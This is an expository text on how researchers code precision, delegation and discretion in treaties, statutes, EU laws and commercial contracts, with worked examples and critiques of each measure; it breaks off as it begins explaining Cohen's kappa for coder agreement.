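Courts made the Sherman Act's vague ban on conspiracies fairly exact one case at a time, although nobody changed its wording. When a court rules that an agreement between two firms to divide up their customers is illegal and gives its reasons, other firms learn that they can't make that kind of agreement, and lawyers can argue from the ruling to similar ones. European competition law hardened in much the same way.

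The wording of the European rules would get the same low precision score in 1960 and in 2000, although the law as applied to firms had become much more precise by then. Abbott and colleagues also count precision that a rule acquires later. A coder has to choose between scoring the original text alone and scoring it together with its case law, and should record the year in either case.

When no court or agency can interpret a rule, the parties interpret it themselves. Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty calls on the parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on nuclear disarmament. The treaty creates no tribunal to judge whether the nuclear powers are doing so, and they judge their own efforts favorably. Self-interpretation still has limits, because other governments can object, as they did over tear gas.

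A vague term in a grant of authority to an international body widens that body's freedom, so vagueness does not always favour the states that signed the text. At the 1998 conference in Rome that founded the International Criminal Court, the United States proposed "clear, precise, and specific definitions" of each crime because it wanted to avoid delegating broadly to the new court. The World Bank's governing documents are imprecise, and the Bank has used the room they leave to write detailed policies on environmental assessment and the treatment of indigenous peoples. These policies bind a borrowing government once the loan agreement includes them.

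The same word can give latitude to different parties. "Appropriate" gives latitude to states when it qualifies a duty on them, but to the International Labour Organization when it qualifies the organisation's power to make "appropriate arrangements" for others to attend its debates. Both uses get the same precision score, so coders can distinguish them only by also recording who decides.

### Why delegation needs a code of its own

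The Rome negotiations illustrate a point that Bradley and Kelley make in *The Concept of International Delegation* (2008). They accept delegation as one component of legalization but think it raises issues that call for separate treatment. Precision is a sign of high legalization but may also be a sign of low delegation, because a body with an exact mandate has less to decide, and adding the dimensions together conceals this.

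They define delegation as two or more states empowering an international body to make decisions or act. The power can be any of eight types: legislative, regulatory, adjudicative, agenda-setting, monitoring and enforcement, policy implementation, research and advice, and redelegation (the power to pass authority on to someone else). One body often holds several. They separate the types because a theory of why states create courts may not explain why states create research bodies. How much authority states have given away also depends on the legal effect of the body's decisions and its independence from the states. Delegation is therefore only partial when a panel of independent scientists gives non-binding advice, or when a committee of government delegates casts binding votes.

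The most detailed scoring of this kind is the Measure of International Authority, the dataset by Liesbet Hooghe, Gary Marks and colleagues that supplied the 76 organisations for the vague-word count. *How We Apply the Coding Scheme* (2017) explains the procedure. The coders cover each organisation for every year from 1950, or its founding if later, to 2010. They first identify its bodies, which may include an assembly, an executive, a secretariat, a consultative body and a dispute settlement body. They then record what each body and the member states may do at five stages: setting the agenda, taking the final decision, opting out, ratifying and settling disputes. They do this for six areas, such as admitting members, suspending them, amending the constitution and setting the budget. The scheme has 34 items and produces 57 to 134 observations per organisation per year.

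Hooghe and Marks distinguish delegation from pooling. Member states delegate when they give authority to an independent body, and they pool when they exercise authority jointly, for instance by majority vote. Bradley and Kelley define delegation more broadly, to include grants of authority to collective bodies made up of states. They would therefore count an assembly of governments that can outvote a member as delegation, while Hooghe and Marks would count it as pooling. Comparing results from the two traditions without checking which definition each uses would be a mistake.

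The coders work from written rules, such as treaties, statutes and rules of procedure, and check their judgements against secondary sources. They also attach a symbol to any score that rests on limited information or contradictory documents, falls between two values, or caused disagreement among coders or experts. Readers can then drop the doubtful scores and see whether a result still holds. Other coding projects could mark scores this way with little effort.

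Written rules do not always show who has authority in practice. The OSCE High Commissioner on National Minorities had a formal mandate only to prevent conflict, but Abbott and colleagues note that the Commissioner also actively promoted legal and non-legal norms. A formal coding would miss this activity, but it does capture large gaps. In 2010, 27 of the 76 organisations (36%) had no third-party dispute settlement.

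### Precision and dispute settlement in treaties

If courts can fill in vague rules, states might write vaguer treaties when they also provide for a court. Koremenos tested this on her random sample of agreements. Koremenos and Hong report that she found a statistically significant relation in which more precise agreements were less likely to give an international body authority to resolve disputes. This fits both the expectation in the economic analysis of law that imprecision leads to delegation and the link that Gastinger and Schmidtke found between delegation and vague words.

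A single legalization score that weights precision and delegation equally gives a precise treaty without a tribunal the same total as a vague treaty with one. The total therefore hides the trade-off between precision and delegation, which is visible in the separate codes.

The cause of the relation is less clear. States that cannot agree on exact terms may turn to a tribunal to supply them later, or states that trust a tribunal may not bother with exact terms. The subject may also explain part of the relation, since human rights agreements are unusually vague and often have dispute resolution provisions. About half of the agreements in Koremenos's sample have such provisions, compared with less than a third of the environmental agreements and roughly twice that share of the human rights agreements.

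Environmental agreements fit the pattern poorly. By Koremenos's coding, they are only somewhat less vague than human rights agreements but have far fewer dispute provisions. Governments are therefore more likely to interpret vague environmental duties for themselves than vague human rights duties. The comparison is rough, because a dispute provision may only require the parties to negotiate. Koremenos therefore codes dispute resolution, punishment and monitoring separately, and records whether states perform each task themselves or delegate it. If they delegate it, she also records whether the body is internal or external to the agreement.

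Research on American statutes suggests that the relation can run the other way. *Legislating for Litigation*, an article on laws that private citizens enforce by suing, links Congress's reliance on such lawsuits to how specifically it writes the substance of a law, and argues that legislators who rely heavily on them have incentives to put more effort into the law itself. Congress can choose between judges and an agency that it funds and questions, and critics of litigation complain that judges are much harder for elected politicians to control. Treaty drafters usually have no such agency. Whether drafters pair a court with vague or exact wording may therefore depend on which other interpreters they could have chosen.

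### The share of provisions that delegate

Discretion in statutes has its own large literature, much of it prompted by a constitutional dispute. The American nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from handing its lawmaking power to the executive branch, and critics have long complained that Congress does so anyway. To test this complaint, Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, measured how much discretion major laws gave the executive. They started with David Mayhew's list of 267 important enactments from 1947 to 1990 and added the important laws of the next Congress. They then removed treaties, constitutional amendments and laws without a sufficient summary in the publication *Congressional Quarterly*, leaving 257 laws.

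For each law they calculated three quantities:

- delegation ratio (r) = major provisions that give the executive discretionary authority ÷ all major provisions
- constraint ratio (c) = (types of procedural constraint in the law ÷ 14) × r
- discretion (d) = r − c

The formula simplifies to d = r × (1 − k/14), where k is the number of constraint types present. These are the 14 types, with the share of laws that contain each.

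| Constraint | What the coder looks for | Share of laws |
|---|---|---|
| Rulemaking requirements | Procedures beyond the general administrative law | 79% |
| Reporting requirements | Reports on the agency's rulemaking | 55% |
| Time limits | Authority that expires | 50% |
| Spending limits | A maximum for an activity | 50% |
| Exemptions | Groups or products outside the regulation for a time | 46% |
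| Appointment limits | Limits on whom the President may appoint | 32% |
| Consultation | A duty to consult others before acting | 29% |
| Appeals | A procedure for people whom a decision harms | 26% |
| Compensation | Concessions to groups that bear costs | 16% |
| Legislative veto | Congress may block a regulation afterwards | 13% |
| Legislative action | Decisions need approval by Congress | 12% |
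| Public hearings | An explicit duty to hold them | 12% |
| Executive action | Decisions need approval by another agency or the President | 11% |
| Direct oversight | An outside review, such as an audit | 7% |

A hypothetical law has 40 major provisions, 12 of which delegate, so its delegation ratio is 12 ÷ 40 = 0.30. It sets a time limit and a spending limit, requires reports and prescribes a rulemaking procedure, which makes four types of constraint (k = 4). The constraint ratio is (4 ÷ 14) × 0.30 ≈ 0.086, and discretion is 0.30 − 0.086 ≈ 0.21. If Congress added three more types of constraint, discretion would fall to 0.15.

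Across the sample, the delegation ratio averages 28% and discretion averages 18%, so the deduction for constraints averages about 10 percentage points. The published table also gives an average constraint ratio of 31%, which matches the unscaled share of constraint types, about 4.3 out of 14. It cannot be c as the formula defines it, since 28 minus 31 is negative.

Epstein and O'Halloran conclude that Congress delegates moderately and with restrictions. They find that laws give about four points less discretion when the President's party does not control both chambers of Congress, a sizeable difference given the average of 18. Laws on more complex subjects, as measured by how many hearings the committee holds, give more discretion. Average discretion fell over the postwar period, almost entirely because Congress added constraints, while the delegation ratio stayed about level. A study that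 recorded only whether laws delegate would have missed this trend.

The index is a share of provisions, so it does not measure how much power each provision gives. The National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958, which created NASA, scores 0.51. The Selective Service Amendments Act of 1969, a short law that freed the President to change how the military draft selected people, scores 1.00. An average of 18% is therefore little reassurance to someone worried about a single sweeping delegation in an otherwise detailed law.

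Constraints have the same difficulty, since each type counts equally. Requiring Congress to approve every decision before it takes effect subtracts one fourteenth of the delegation ratio, and so does requiring reports. The index also ignores how tight a constraint is. Epstein and O'Halloran give the example of a law that lets an agency set farm price supports between 60% and 90% of parity, a benchmark for fair farm prices. Narrowing the range to 85–90% would leave the agency much less choice but would not change the score.

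Relying on summaries causes a different error. Twenty-five of the 257 laws (10%) score zero because *Congressional Quarterly* listed no major provision that delegated authority. One of them is the Internal Revenue Code of 1954, with 71 major provisions, even though it authorises the Treasury to issue all "needful" regulations to enforce it. *How many major US laws delegate to federal agencies* uses text searches and records of agencies' regulatory activity for significant laws from 1947 to 2016, and finds delegation in more than 99% of them. A zero on the index is best read as meaning that no delegation was important enough to appear in the summary.

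### European Union laws

The measure has to be adapted for the European Union because both national governments and the European Commission implement EU laws. Fabio Franchino did this using 158 major laws adopted between 1958 and 1997, according to a review by Häge (2008). His main conclusion, in *The Powers of the Union* (2007), is that most EU laws leave national administrations ample discretion and tightly limit the Commission's involvement. Averaging the two into one discretion score per law would hide this difference.

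The EU version has 12 types of constraint instead of 14 (Franchino 2023, *Concepts and measures of bureaucratic constraints in European Union laws*). The invented law with four constraints would score 0.20 with 12 types and 0.21 with 14. The gap is small, but it means European and American scores are not on quite the same scale. The lists also come from different legal systems, so researchers can compare laws within each system with more confidence than across them.

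*Identifying Delegation and Constraints in Legislative Texts* (Pagano, Franchino and colleagues, 2024) automates the slow work of reading hundreds of laws by hand. Its software finds the sentence structures that EU legislators use to grant or limit authority, and identifies the actors named in each sentence. This measures delegation more directly than counting vague words does, because it records who receives the power. The software may still miss grants of authority that are worded unusually.

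### Statute length

Counting words is a much quicker way to measure discretion. In *Deliberate Discretion* (2002), John Huber and Charles Shipan use a statute's length to measure how detailed it is, and treat more detailed statutes as leaving less discretion. According to Wikisum, an archive of unsigned reading notes, they reason that longer statutes generally contain more language about what officials must do and relatively little about procedure. One of their cases is state laws on managed care in Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Idaho passed a short, general law that authorised an agency to set up managed care, while Texas passed a longer one that specified the system's design.

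The comparison works because both states were legislating on the same problem at about the same time. Across different subjects, length also reflects how much ground a law covers. It can fail even on one subject, as a rule on workplace exposure to benzene shows. Epstein and O'Halloran observe that Congress could have written a limit of one part per million into the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 and left the Secretary of Labor almost no choice. Here are two invented ways to write the provision:

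| Wording | Words | Discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne benzene shall not exceed one part per million | 9 | Almost none |
| The Secretary shall limit airborne benzene to whatever level the Secretary considers appropriate after weighing health, cost, feasibility and any other relevant factor | 23 | Very wide |

By length, the second wording is the more constraining one.

The sample of major laws contains a similar case. The law with the most delegating provisions has 187 of them, so it must have at least 187 major provisions, more than four times the average of 45. Judging discretion by length would place this law among those that leave the least, but counting delegations would place it first. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, which overhauled American financial regulation, ran to more than 800 pages, but much of that length consists of instructions for others to decide, and the act directed agencies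 to write hundreds of rules.

Bolton and Thrower (2015) argue that page counts mainly capture constraints and may overlook how much authority a law delegates. They also criticize the Epstein and O'Halloran index because it covers a small subset of legislation and misses key aspects of those laws. Page counts are defensible for many statutes on one subject, where the unusual cases may average out. For a single document or a handful, a coder has to find and read the delegations.

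### Four questions for any text

Coders of treaties and statutes collect much the same information, which reduces to four questions that also suit texts with only one author. The table gives the answers for two treaties and for a policy that a company writes for itself, like most AI developers' safety frameworks.

| Question | 1963 test-ban treaty | European Convention on Human Rights | A company's own policy |
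|---|---|---|---|
| Who may interpret it? | Each party | The European Court of Human Rights | The company |
| Who may amend it? | A majority of the parties, including all three original ones | The member states, by a further treaty | The company |
| Who checks compliance? | Each party, by its own means | The Court, when a person or a state complains | The company, unless it brings in an outsider |
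| Who may sanction a breach? | Nobody under the treaty | The Court, which can order compensation | Nobody under the policy |

Other laws may change these answers, so the coder should look for them before filling in the last column. Each answer should also record whether the decision is binding, how independent the decision-maker is, and who can start the process. The coder needs to check independence because boards with similar names can differ. At the Centre for Agricultural Bioscience International, an intergovernmental research organisation, six of the nine governing board members sit as private individuals, while similarly named boards at other organisations are made up of government delegates.

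Coders can also misread amendment rules. The top assembly of the World Intellectual Property Organization can approve constitutional changes by simple majority, but only after two older unions within the organisation have each passed them by a three-quarters majority. A coder who read only the assembly's rule would think the text easy to change. Amendment rules are usually simpler in a company's policy, and more important. An outside auditor may have full authority to check compliance, but that authority does little to constrain a company that can rewrite the policy the week before the audit.

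## Measuring completeness and discretion in contracts

A company can rewrite its own policy alone, but a party to a contract normally needs the other party's consent to change it. Each side also stands to lose if the other exploits a gap. Economists and lawyers have therefore studied which matters the parties settle at signing and which they leave for later, in agreements such as aircraft engine purchases, dam licences, utilities' commercial contracts and union agreements.

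### Why parties leave gaps

Limited foresight and the cost of drafting leave gaps in practically every contract. *Contracting officer workload, incomplete contracting, and contractual terms* shows the effect of drafting costs in 150,000 contracts from 85 US government procurement offices over 11 years. When retirements raised the workload, offices used fewer firm-fixed-price contracts, and costs and the risk of renegotiation both rose.

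Other gaps concern facts that a court could not establish. Economists call a fact observable if the other party can see it and verifiable if a court can confirm it at reasonable cost. A client may know that a consultant has been putting in little effort for months but be unable to prove it. A promise to "work hard" would then be of little use, even if both sides clearly understood it.

Parties may also use vague terms for a foreseeable and provable event because it is unlikely. Suppose a precise clause costs $50,000 more to negotiate than a vague one, and a lawsuit over the vague one would cost $2 million. The vague clause is cheaper if the chance of a lawsuit is below 2.5% (50,000 ÷ 2,000,000). Scott and Triantis analyse contracts as a trade-off between spending on drafting and spending on enforcement. They point out that parties can make litigation more cost-effective by agreeing in advance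 who has to prove what, which makes vague terms more attractive.

Sanga (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, studies a less obvious motive for leaving a contract incomplete. If a court cannot verify part of what one party does, the best contract may leave the other party discretion over something a court could verify. An employer who cannot prove that an engineer was uncreative might keep the annual bonus discretionary, although a fixed bonus would be easy to write and enforce. Someone who reads only the text cannot tell this kind of gap from an oversight.

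The economists Pierpaolo Battigalli and Giovanni Maggi distinguish two forms of incompleteness, and *The Language of Contract* (Ash, MacLeod and Naidu, 2019) uses their distinction. It is easiest to see in a small invented contract for clearing a path.

| Form | What the contract provides | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| Complete on this point | An action for each event | Clear the path by 8 a.m. if more than 5 cm of snow has fallen; otherwise do nothing |
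| Discretion | No action for the event | (The contract does not mention snow) |
| Rigidity | The same action whatever happens | Clear the path by 8 a.m. every day |

Measures of contracts often confuse rigidity with completeness. A clause that requires someone to shovel the path every day is precise, but it is incomplete because it applies whether or not there is snow.

### Ranking engine contracts by price

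Crocker and Reynolds (1993), in *The Efficiency of Incomplete Contracts*, studied how the US Air Force bought aircraft engines. They argue that a more complete contract makes it harder for either side to exploit the other later, but costs more to design. The best degree of completeness balances this protection against the design cost and should depend on observable features of the parties and the purchase.

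*Relational Contract* (Reynolds 1989), a doctoral thesis that Crocker supervised, describes the coding for an earlier analysis of the same subject, so the published estimates may differ from the figures here. Reynolds spent 81 days at an Air Force installation reading 13 contracts with two manufacturers, along with about 1,500 modifications. From these documents he took 44 engine purchases, dated 1970 to 1987, and scored each by how firmly it fixed the price at signing.

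| Score | Type of price | What remains open at signing |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Firm fixed price | Nothing about the price |
| 8 | Fixed price with economic adjustment | A formula moves the price with labour and material costs |
| 7 | Fixed price with partial adjustment | As above, but the adjustment is only partial |
| 6 | Not-to-exceed price with economic adjustment | The price, under a ceiling that a formula can move |
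| 5 | Not-to-exceed price | The price, under a ceiling |
| 4 | Incentive price with firm targets | The final cost, which the parties share by formula |
| 3 | Ceiling first, then type 4 | The targets and the final cost |
| 2 | Ceiling first, then type 1 | Initial targets, later targets and the final cost |
| 1 | Incentive price with successive targets | Later targets and the final cost |

Under an incentive price, the parties might set a target cost of $100,000, a target profit of $15,000, a ceiling price of $125,000 and a rule that the government bears 60% of any overrun. If the engine costs $110,000 to build, the manufacturer bears 40% of the extra $10,000, so its profit falls to $11,000 and the government pays $121,000. At a cost of about $116,670, the price reaches the ceiling, and the manufacturer bears all further costs.

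Reynolds separates adjustment by formula from renegotiation. With a formula tied to a cost index, the parties agree at signing how the price will change with costs, and neither can influence the adjustment afterwards. If they renegotiate instead, both have a say later, and the result depends on who is in the stronger position. This distinction is useful for any text that provides for its own revision.

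The scale measures how much of the price the parties fix in advance, which is not quite the same as completeness. A firm fixed price does not change if the cost of steel doubles, so it is rigid in Battigalli and Maggi's terms. A price with a cost formula changes with events and is arguably more complete, but it scores one point lower. The thesis is also inconsistent in the middle of the scale. Its text describes a plain ceiling price as tighter than one with economic adjustment, but its scores rank them in the opposite order.

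Reynolds expected looser prices when delivery was further away and when the technology was less certain, and tighter prices when the manufacturer had a worse reputation. He measured reputation by counting decided legal cases involving the manufacturer, its parent company and the parent's other subsidiaries over about five years. He measured technological uncertainty by counting the design changes the Air Force approved between one purchase and the next. These regression estimates are changes in the nine-point score, with standard errors in brackets.

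| One more | Without a time trend | With a time trend |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter until delivery | −0.068 (0.035) | −0.073 (0.025) |
| Legal case | 0.538 (0.048) | 0.284 (0.053) |
| Design change | −0.008 (0.005) | −0.012 (0.004) |

When the model includes a time trend, delivery two years later is associated with pricing about 0.6 points looser, and five more legal cases with pricing about 1.4 points tighter. All three signs match the predictions. These estimates assume that every step on the scale is the same size, which the contracting officers believed but Reynolds doubted. He therefore also ran an ordered probit, which needs only the ranking, on a simpler five-step scale, and the signs stayed the same.

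The evidence is weaker than the standard errors indicate. Thirteen of the 44 purchases date from one quarter at the start of 1984, when the Air Force brought in a second manufacturer. These 13 share the same bargaining situation and have only two reputation scores, one for each manufacturer, so they are not independent observations. The number of legal cases also rose over the period while the engine matured and prices became firmer, so adding a time trend cuts the estimate for legal cases almost in half. When Reynolds corrected for the parties negotiating delivery dates themselves, the results for delivery and design changes held only with the time trend included.

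The coding is still attractive because its categories come from procurement law, a reader can find the price clause quickly, and the officers who wrote the contracts helped rank the categories. But it covers only the price term, so a purchase with a firm price and a loose promise about engine quality would receive the top score.

### Flexibility in dam licences

*Determinants of contract completeness* (Kosnik, 2014) applies the same theory to licences for operating hydroelectric dams in the United States. Kosnik describes a choice between a flexible but incomplete licence and a rigid but comprehensive one. In licences from 1977 to 2007, flexibility increased as environmental concerns grew. Kosnik reads this as confirmation of the theory, since leaving terms open makes more sense when future needs are harder to predict, such as which fish will need protecting decades into a licence.

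A licence differs from a purchase because a public agency grants it and may keep the power to change its conditions. A flexible term may therefore give the regulator more latitude and the dam owner less certainty, which a single flexibility score does not show.

### Counting rigidity words

Moszoro, Spiller and Stolorz (2016), in *Rigidity of Public Contracts*, studied far more contracts with far less reading. American companies with publicly traded securities must file their important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator. The researchers downloaded 206,677 filings from 1998 to 2013 and obtained 7,190 commercial contracts and amendments. Of these, 889 came from utilities or from partly regulated industries such as telecommunications. They call these contracts "public", although the filer is usually a company and the other party may be one too.

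They argue that public contracts need rigid terms because rivals, journalists and political opponents may attack them. In their model an official chooses the level of rigidity, R, that minimises

total cost = T × ρ(R) × τ(R) + K(R)

where T is the political damage from a successful challenge, ρ the chance that somebody brings one, τ the chance that it succeeds, and K the cost of writing and running the contract. More rigidity lowers ρ and τ but raises K. An official with more to lose from a challenge should therefore choose a more rigid contract, even if it suits the work less well.

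To measure rigidity, Moszoro and colleagues counted these words and their variants:

| Category | Words |
|---|---|
| Arbitration | arbitration, conciliation, settlement, whereas |
| Certification | certification, regulation |
| Evaluation | obligation, quality, scrutiny |
| Litigation | dispute, indictment, jury, litigation |
| Penalties | fine, penalty, sanction |
| Termination | dissolution, termination |
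| Design | anticipation, planning, scenario |

The score for a category is the logarithm of its word count divided by the contract's length. Length is estimated from how often "the", "and" and "of" occur, because stray formatting code in the files would distort an ordinary word count.

Utilities' contracts were about 25% longer than private ones after statistical controls, and they used words from the arbitration, evaluation, litigation and penalty categories roughly 30% more often. The two groups did not differ significantly in their use of eight flexibility words, including "reasonable", "timely" and "good faith". Among the public contracts, those from states where the governor had won by less than 10 percentage points were about 26% longer, and they used arbitration words 32% more often and litigation words 23% more often. Private contracts showed no such pattern, which favours the political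 explanation over some general feature of those states.

The word list is crude, since many formal contracts open with "whereas" clauses about the background, which have nothing to do with arbitration, and "settlement" can simply mean payment. The score also covers only contracts in which a category appears at least once, so a contract with no arbitration terms is left out of that comparison instead of counting as zero. Moszoro and colleagues acknowledge that utilities do not buy the same things as other companies, and suggest comparing contracts for a single product, such as turbines, across different buyers.

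A more serious problem is that most of the words concern what happens when something goes wrong. The category closest to describing the work, design, showed no significant difference. A contract whose main promise is vague needs a thorough dispute procedure, which will contain words like "arbitration" and "dispute". The contract would then score as rigid partly because its central duty is vague.

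### Rights and duties in union contracts

Ash, MacLeod and Naidu collected 29,841 English-language agreements between Canadian employers and unions from 1986 to 2015. With about five agreements per company, they can compare successive agreements between the same parties. They used software to extract obligations and entitlements from the sentences. Employers and workers had about the same number of obligations, but workers had almost all the entitlements.

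Arold, Ash and colleagues (2025), in *Worker Rights in Collective Bargaining*, develop the method further. They treat "workers shall receive" as a right and "the employer shall provide" as an obligation, so the class of a "shall" clause depends on its subject and main verb. They evaluated pairs of clauses to check the results, which they also compared with surveys of companies' personnel practices. The first two sentences below follow their examples, and the others extend the same reasoning.

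| Sentence | Class | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Workers shall receive two breaks per shift | Right | Workers |
| The employer shall provide two breaks per shift | Obligation | Workers |
| Workers shall wear safety boots | Obligation | Mainly the employer |
| Workers may exchange shifts | Permission | Workers |
| The employer shall not schedule split shifts | Prohibition | Workers |

The first two sentences give workers the same thing. If a union's lawyers prefer to begin sentences with "workers", the agreement will appear to contain more rights and fewer employer duties. A coder can reduce this problem by asking, for each sentence, who could complain if somebody ignored it.

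Employers can have a lot of control even when the agreement lists few of their entitlements, because management in a unionised workplace usually keeps whatever powers the agreement does not limit. In Battigalli and Maggi's terms, the agreement's silence leaves discretion, and the employer exercises it. A measure that counts only sentences will miss this discretion, which is the largest source of authority in the contract.

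The measures are related to taxes, wages and strikes. Arold and colleagues find that higher income taxes raise the share of clauses that give workers rights and reduce pre-tax wages, as one would expect if unions switch from taxed pay to untaxed benefits. From these and other estimates, they infer that a one-standard-deviation increase in worker rights is worth about 5.7% of wages, or about $3,400 a year on a salary of $60,000. The 2019 draft reports that strikes are more likely after inflation exceeds the agreed pay rises, but that this effect is weaker where workers have more control.

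These studies measure who holds rights and duties, not how many events a contract covers. Higbee, Jennejohn and colleagues (2026) also analyze text, using language processing to study new provisions in company mergers. They argue that negotiators usually settle the price first and most other terms later, while standard theory assumes the reverse. If they are right, a clause's vagueness may be weak evidence about the price, because the parties had already agreed on it.

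### "Best efforts" and material adverse change

Months can pass between signing a merger agreement and closing the deal. Most agreements therefore include a material adverse change (MAC) clause, which lets the buyer walk away if something seriously damages the target company in the meantime. Choi and Triantis (2010), in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design*, note that few of these clauses set a numerical threshold for the damage, though lawyers could easily write one based on revenue, earnings or the share price.

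Material adverse effect clauses usually pair a vague standard with a detailed list of exceptions. Well over 90% of the large deals in bar association surveys excluded changes in the general economy, typically unless they hurt the target disproportionately. The exceptions remove risks the seller cannot control, so the clause mainly covers the target's own problems. Even so, nobody can say in advance how bad a change must be to trigger the clause.

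Delaware's courts, which hear many of these cases, have read MAC clauses narrowly. In 2001 Tyson Foods tried to abandon its purchase of the meat company IBP, partly because IBP's quarterly earnings had fallen 64% from a year earlier. The court ordered Tyson to complete the deal, reasoning that a MAC must threaten a company's earnings for a long time and that a short dip is not enough. A clause with an exact threshold, such as a 50% fall in quarterly earnings, would have been easy to apply, but it would have let Tyson out of the deal, which was the wrong result if the court was right about IBP.

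"Best efforts" clauses apply the same approach to conduct. In the agreement for Pfizer's purchase of Wyeth, a rival drug company, each side promised its "reasonable best efforts" to obtain the approvals the merger needed. Nobody could list every useful step in advance, and a company could keep a precise promise, such as holding three meetings with the antitrust authority, without really trying to get approval.

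### How a vague clause can work better

Kaplow argues that standards cost less to draft than rules but more to enforce, which gives only one reason to prefer vague wording. Choi and Triantis add that expensive litigation can also be useful because it discourages weak claims. Their argument is based on a seller's decision whether to sue when a buyer walks away.

In a hypothetical deal, the buyer claims a material adverse change (MAC) and refuses to close. The seller knows whether its business has collapsed, but a court can't be certain. A seller whose business is sound therefore wins 80% of the time, and one whose business has collapsed wins 20%. Suing costs the seller $30 million, and each side pays its own lawyers. A seller sues if the chance of winning times the amount at stake exceeds the cost.

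| Amount at stake | Sound seller's expected gain | Collapsed seller's expected gain | Who sues |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | 20 − 30 = −10 | 5 − 30 = −25 | Neither |
| $100 million | 80 − 30 = 50 | 20 − 30 = −10 | Only the sound seller |
| $200 million | 160 − 30 = 130 | 40 − 30 = 10 | Both |

In the middle row, the seller sues only when it knows that the buyer has invented the MAC. That buyer will probably lose the lawsuit, while a buyer with a real complaint can leave the deal. The seller therefore has a reason to look after the business before closing. In general, the decision to sue separates invented claims from real ones when the cost of suing divided by the stake lies between the seller's chance of winning against a real claim and its chance against an invented one, here 0.2 and 0.8.

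A precise test that cost almost nothing to prove, such as a fall in earnings of a stated size, would remove the screen. A collapsed seller whose figures happened to look good could then enforce the deal at no risk. Parties can also move the stake into the right range by agreeing on a fee that the buyer pays to walk away, which replaces the larger loss the seller would otherwise sue over. The fee is typically 2% to 4% of the price, according to Choi and Triantis, which could cut the stake on a $1 billion deal to $20–40 million. The screen in this example needs a stake between $37.5 million and $150 million, so most fees of 2% to 4% would be too small.

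The argument depends on courts being able to tell good claims from bad ones. If both sellers won half the time, both would make the same decision and the lawsuit would reveal nothing. The same problem arises if courts always favour sellers. When Choi and Triantis wrote, no Delaware court had ever found a MAC, so even a collapsed seller could expect to win. The clause still affected bargaining. In 2007 the buyer of a mortgage lender, Accredited Home Lenders, claimed a MAC and got the price cut by 22%, from $15.10 to $11.75 a share. Delaware's Court of Chancery first let a buyer out on this ground in 2018, in *Akorn v. Fresenius*, which made the threat of claiming a MAC more credible.

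Choi and Triantis show that vagueness can help under certain conditions. They do not compare vagueness with the other tools parties could use for the same purpose, so their argument does not establish that a particular vague clause was a good choice. Still, it means that a low precision score is not evidence of poor drafting when a competent court would enforce the contract.

### One clause in two versions

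The measures are easiest to tell apart when applied to the same subject. Here are two invented versions of a seller's promise about the period before closing, loosely modelled on the Pfizer–Wyeth agreement.

Open version: "Until closing, the seller shall use reasonable best efforts to preserve its business and shall not make any material acquisition."

A more complete version would read, "Until closing, the seller shall not acquire any business for more than $50 million, or spend more than $200 million on acquisitions in total, without the buyer's written consent. If the buyer does not reply within ten days, the seller may proceed. If the seller exceeds either limit without consent, the buyer may terminate this agreement."

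| Count | Open | More complete |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 20 | 56 |
| Numerical limits, including deadlines | 0 | 3 |
| Events with a stated outcome | 0 | 3 (consent, silence, breach) |
| Sentences with one of the seven core vague words | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Rigidity words from Moszoro and colleagues | 0 | 1 ("terminate") |
| Flexibility words from Moszoro and colleagues | 1 ("reasonable") | 0 |
| Uses of "shall" | 2 | 1 |
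| Uses of "may" | 0 | 2 |

Most of the counts rank the two versions the same way, but some capture more of the difference between them than others. The number of events with a stated outcome comes closest to the economic meaning of completeness, and a coder has to read the clause to find it. The rigidity count picks up only one word in the longer version and misses both spending limits. The open version would look stricter on the "shall" count because it contains two duties.

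The longer version is complete only about acquisitions, so a seller could close its best factory or lose its chief scientists without breaking it. The open version would cover both. The Pfizer–Wyeth agreement avoids this gap by combining the two. Wyeth promised reasonable best efforts to preserve its assets, keep its key employees and maintain its relations with customers. The agreement also capped acquisitions at $50 million each and $200 million in total, limited capital spending to $1.2 billion, and barred new employment agreements for anyone with a base salary of $215,000 or more. It provided that these specific limits do not narrow the general promise. A coder who scored the provisions separately and averaged them would report medium precision, although the combination is stricter than either part.

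### When there is no second party, exchange or court

All these measures were developed for agreements in which two parties trade something and a court or arbitrator can enforce the terms. The table shows what each measure would lose if one of those conditions were missing.

| Measure | No second party | No exchange | No court or arbitrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine price scale | Nobody bargains over how firm the price is | There is no price to score | A firm price depends on the buyer's willingness to pay |
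| Rigidity words | Penalty and termination terms have nobody to invoke them | Length and wording no longer reflect the cost of a deal | Litigation and arbitration words disappear, so the score falls for reasons unrelated to rigidity |
| Rights and duties | A right has no holder who agreed to it | Researchers cannot value rights against wages | A right becomes a statement of intent |
| Strategic vagueness | Nobody can sue | Nothing is at stake in a lawsuit | The author decides what "best efforts" means |

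Some arrangements meet only part of these conditions. A dam licence is not an ordinary exchange, but it involves a holder, a regulator and courts. Outsiders may challenge public contracts, and Moszoro and colleagues theorize that this is why those contracts are worded rigidly. A company's published policy can lack all three, since it may promise nothing to anyone in particular, receive nothing in return and give courts no role. Public criticism may still lead the company to write carefully, but critics usually cannot make it hand over evidence, as the other side in a lawsuit often can.

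The effect is especially large for vague wording. In the invented merger, "material" was useful because a seller could pay to have an informed outsider apply it. If a company promises "reasonable" precautions in a document that only it interprets, nobody risks money in court over what the word means, so no lawsuit reveals what the company knows. Counting the events for which such a document states an outcome still works, because it requires only the text.

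## Checking the codes: coder agreement and links to compliance

Even counting the events for which a clause states an outcome depends on what the coder treats as an event. Before relying on any of these codes, a researcher can check whether independent coders give the same text the same code, and whether the codes predict anything outside the text, such as whether the parties keep their promises. A code can do well on the first check and badly on the second, because coders may agree perfectly about a feature that doesn't affect anyone's behaviour.

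### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of texts to which two coders give the same code. It overstates how reliable they are, because two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, which takes its name from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

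Kappa is 1 if the coders always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. Suppose two coders read the same 100 provisions and judge whether each one sets an exact standard of conduct and whether it contains a penalty.

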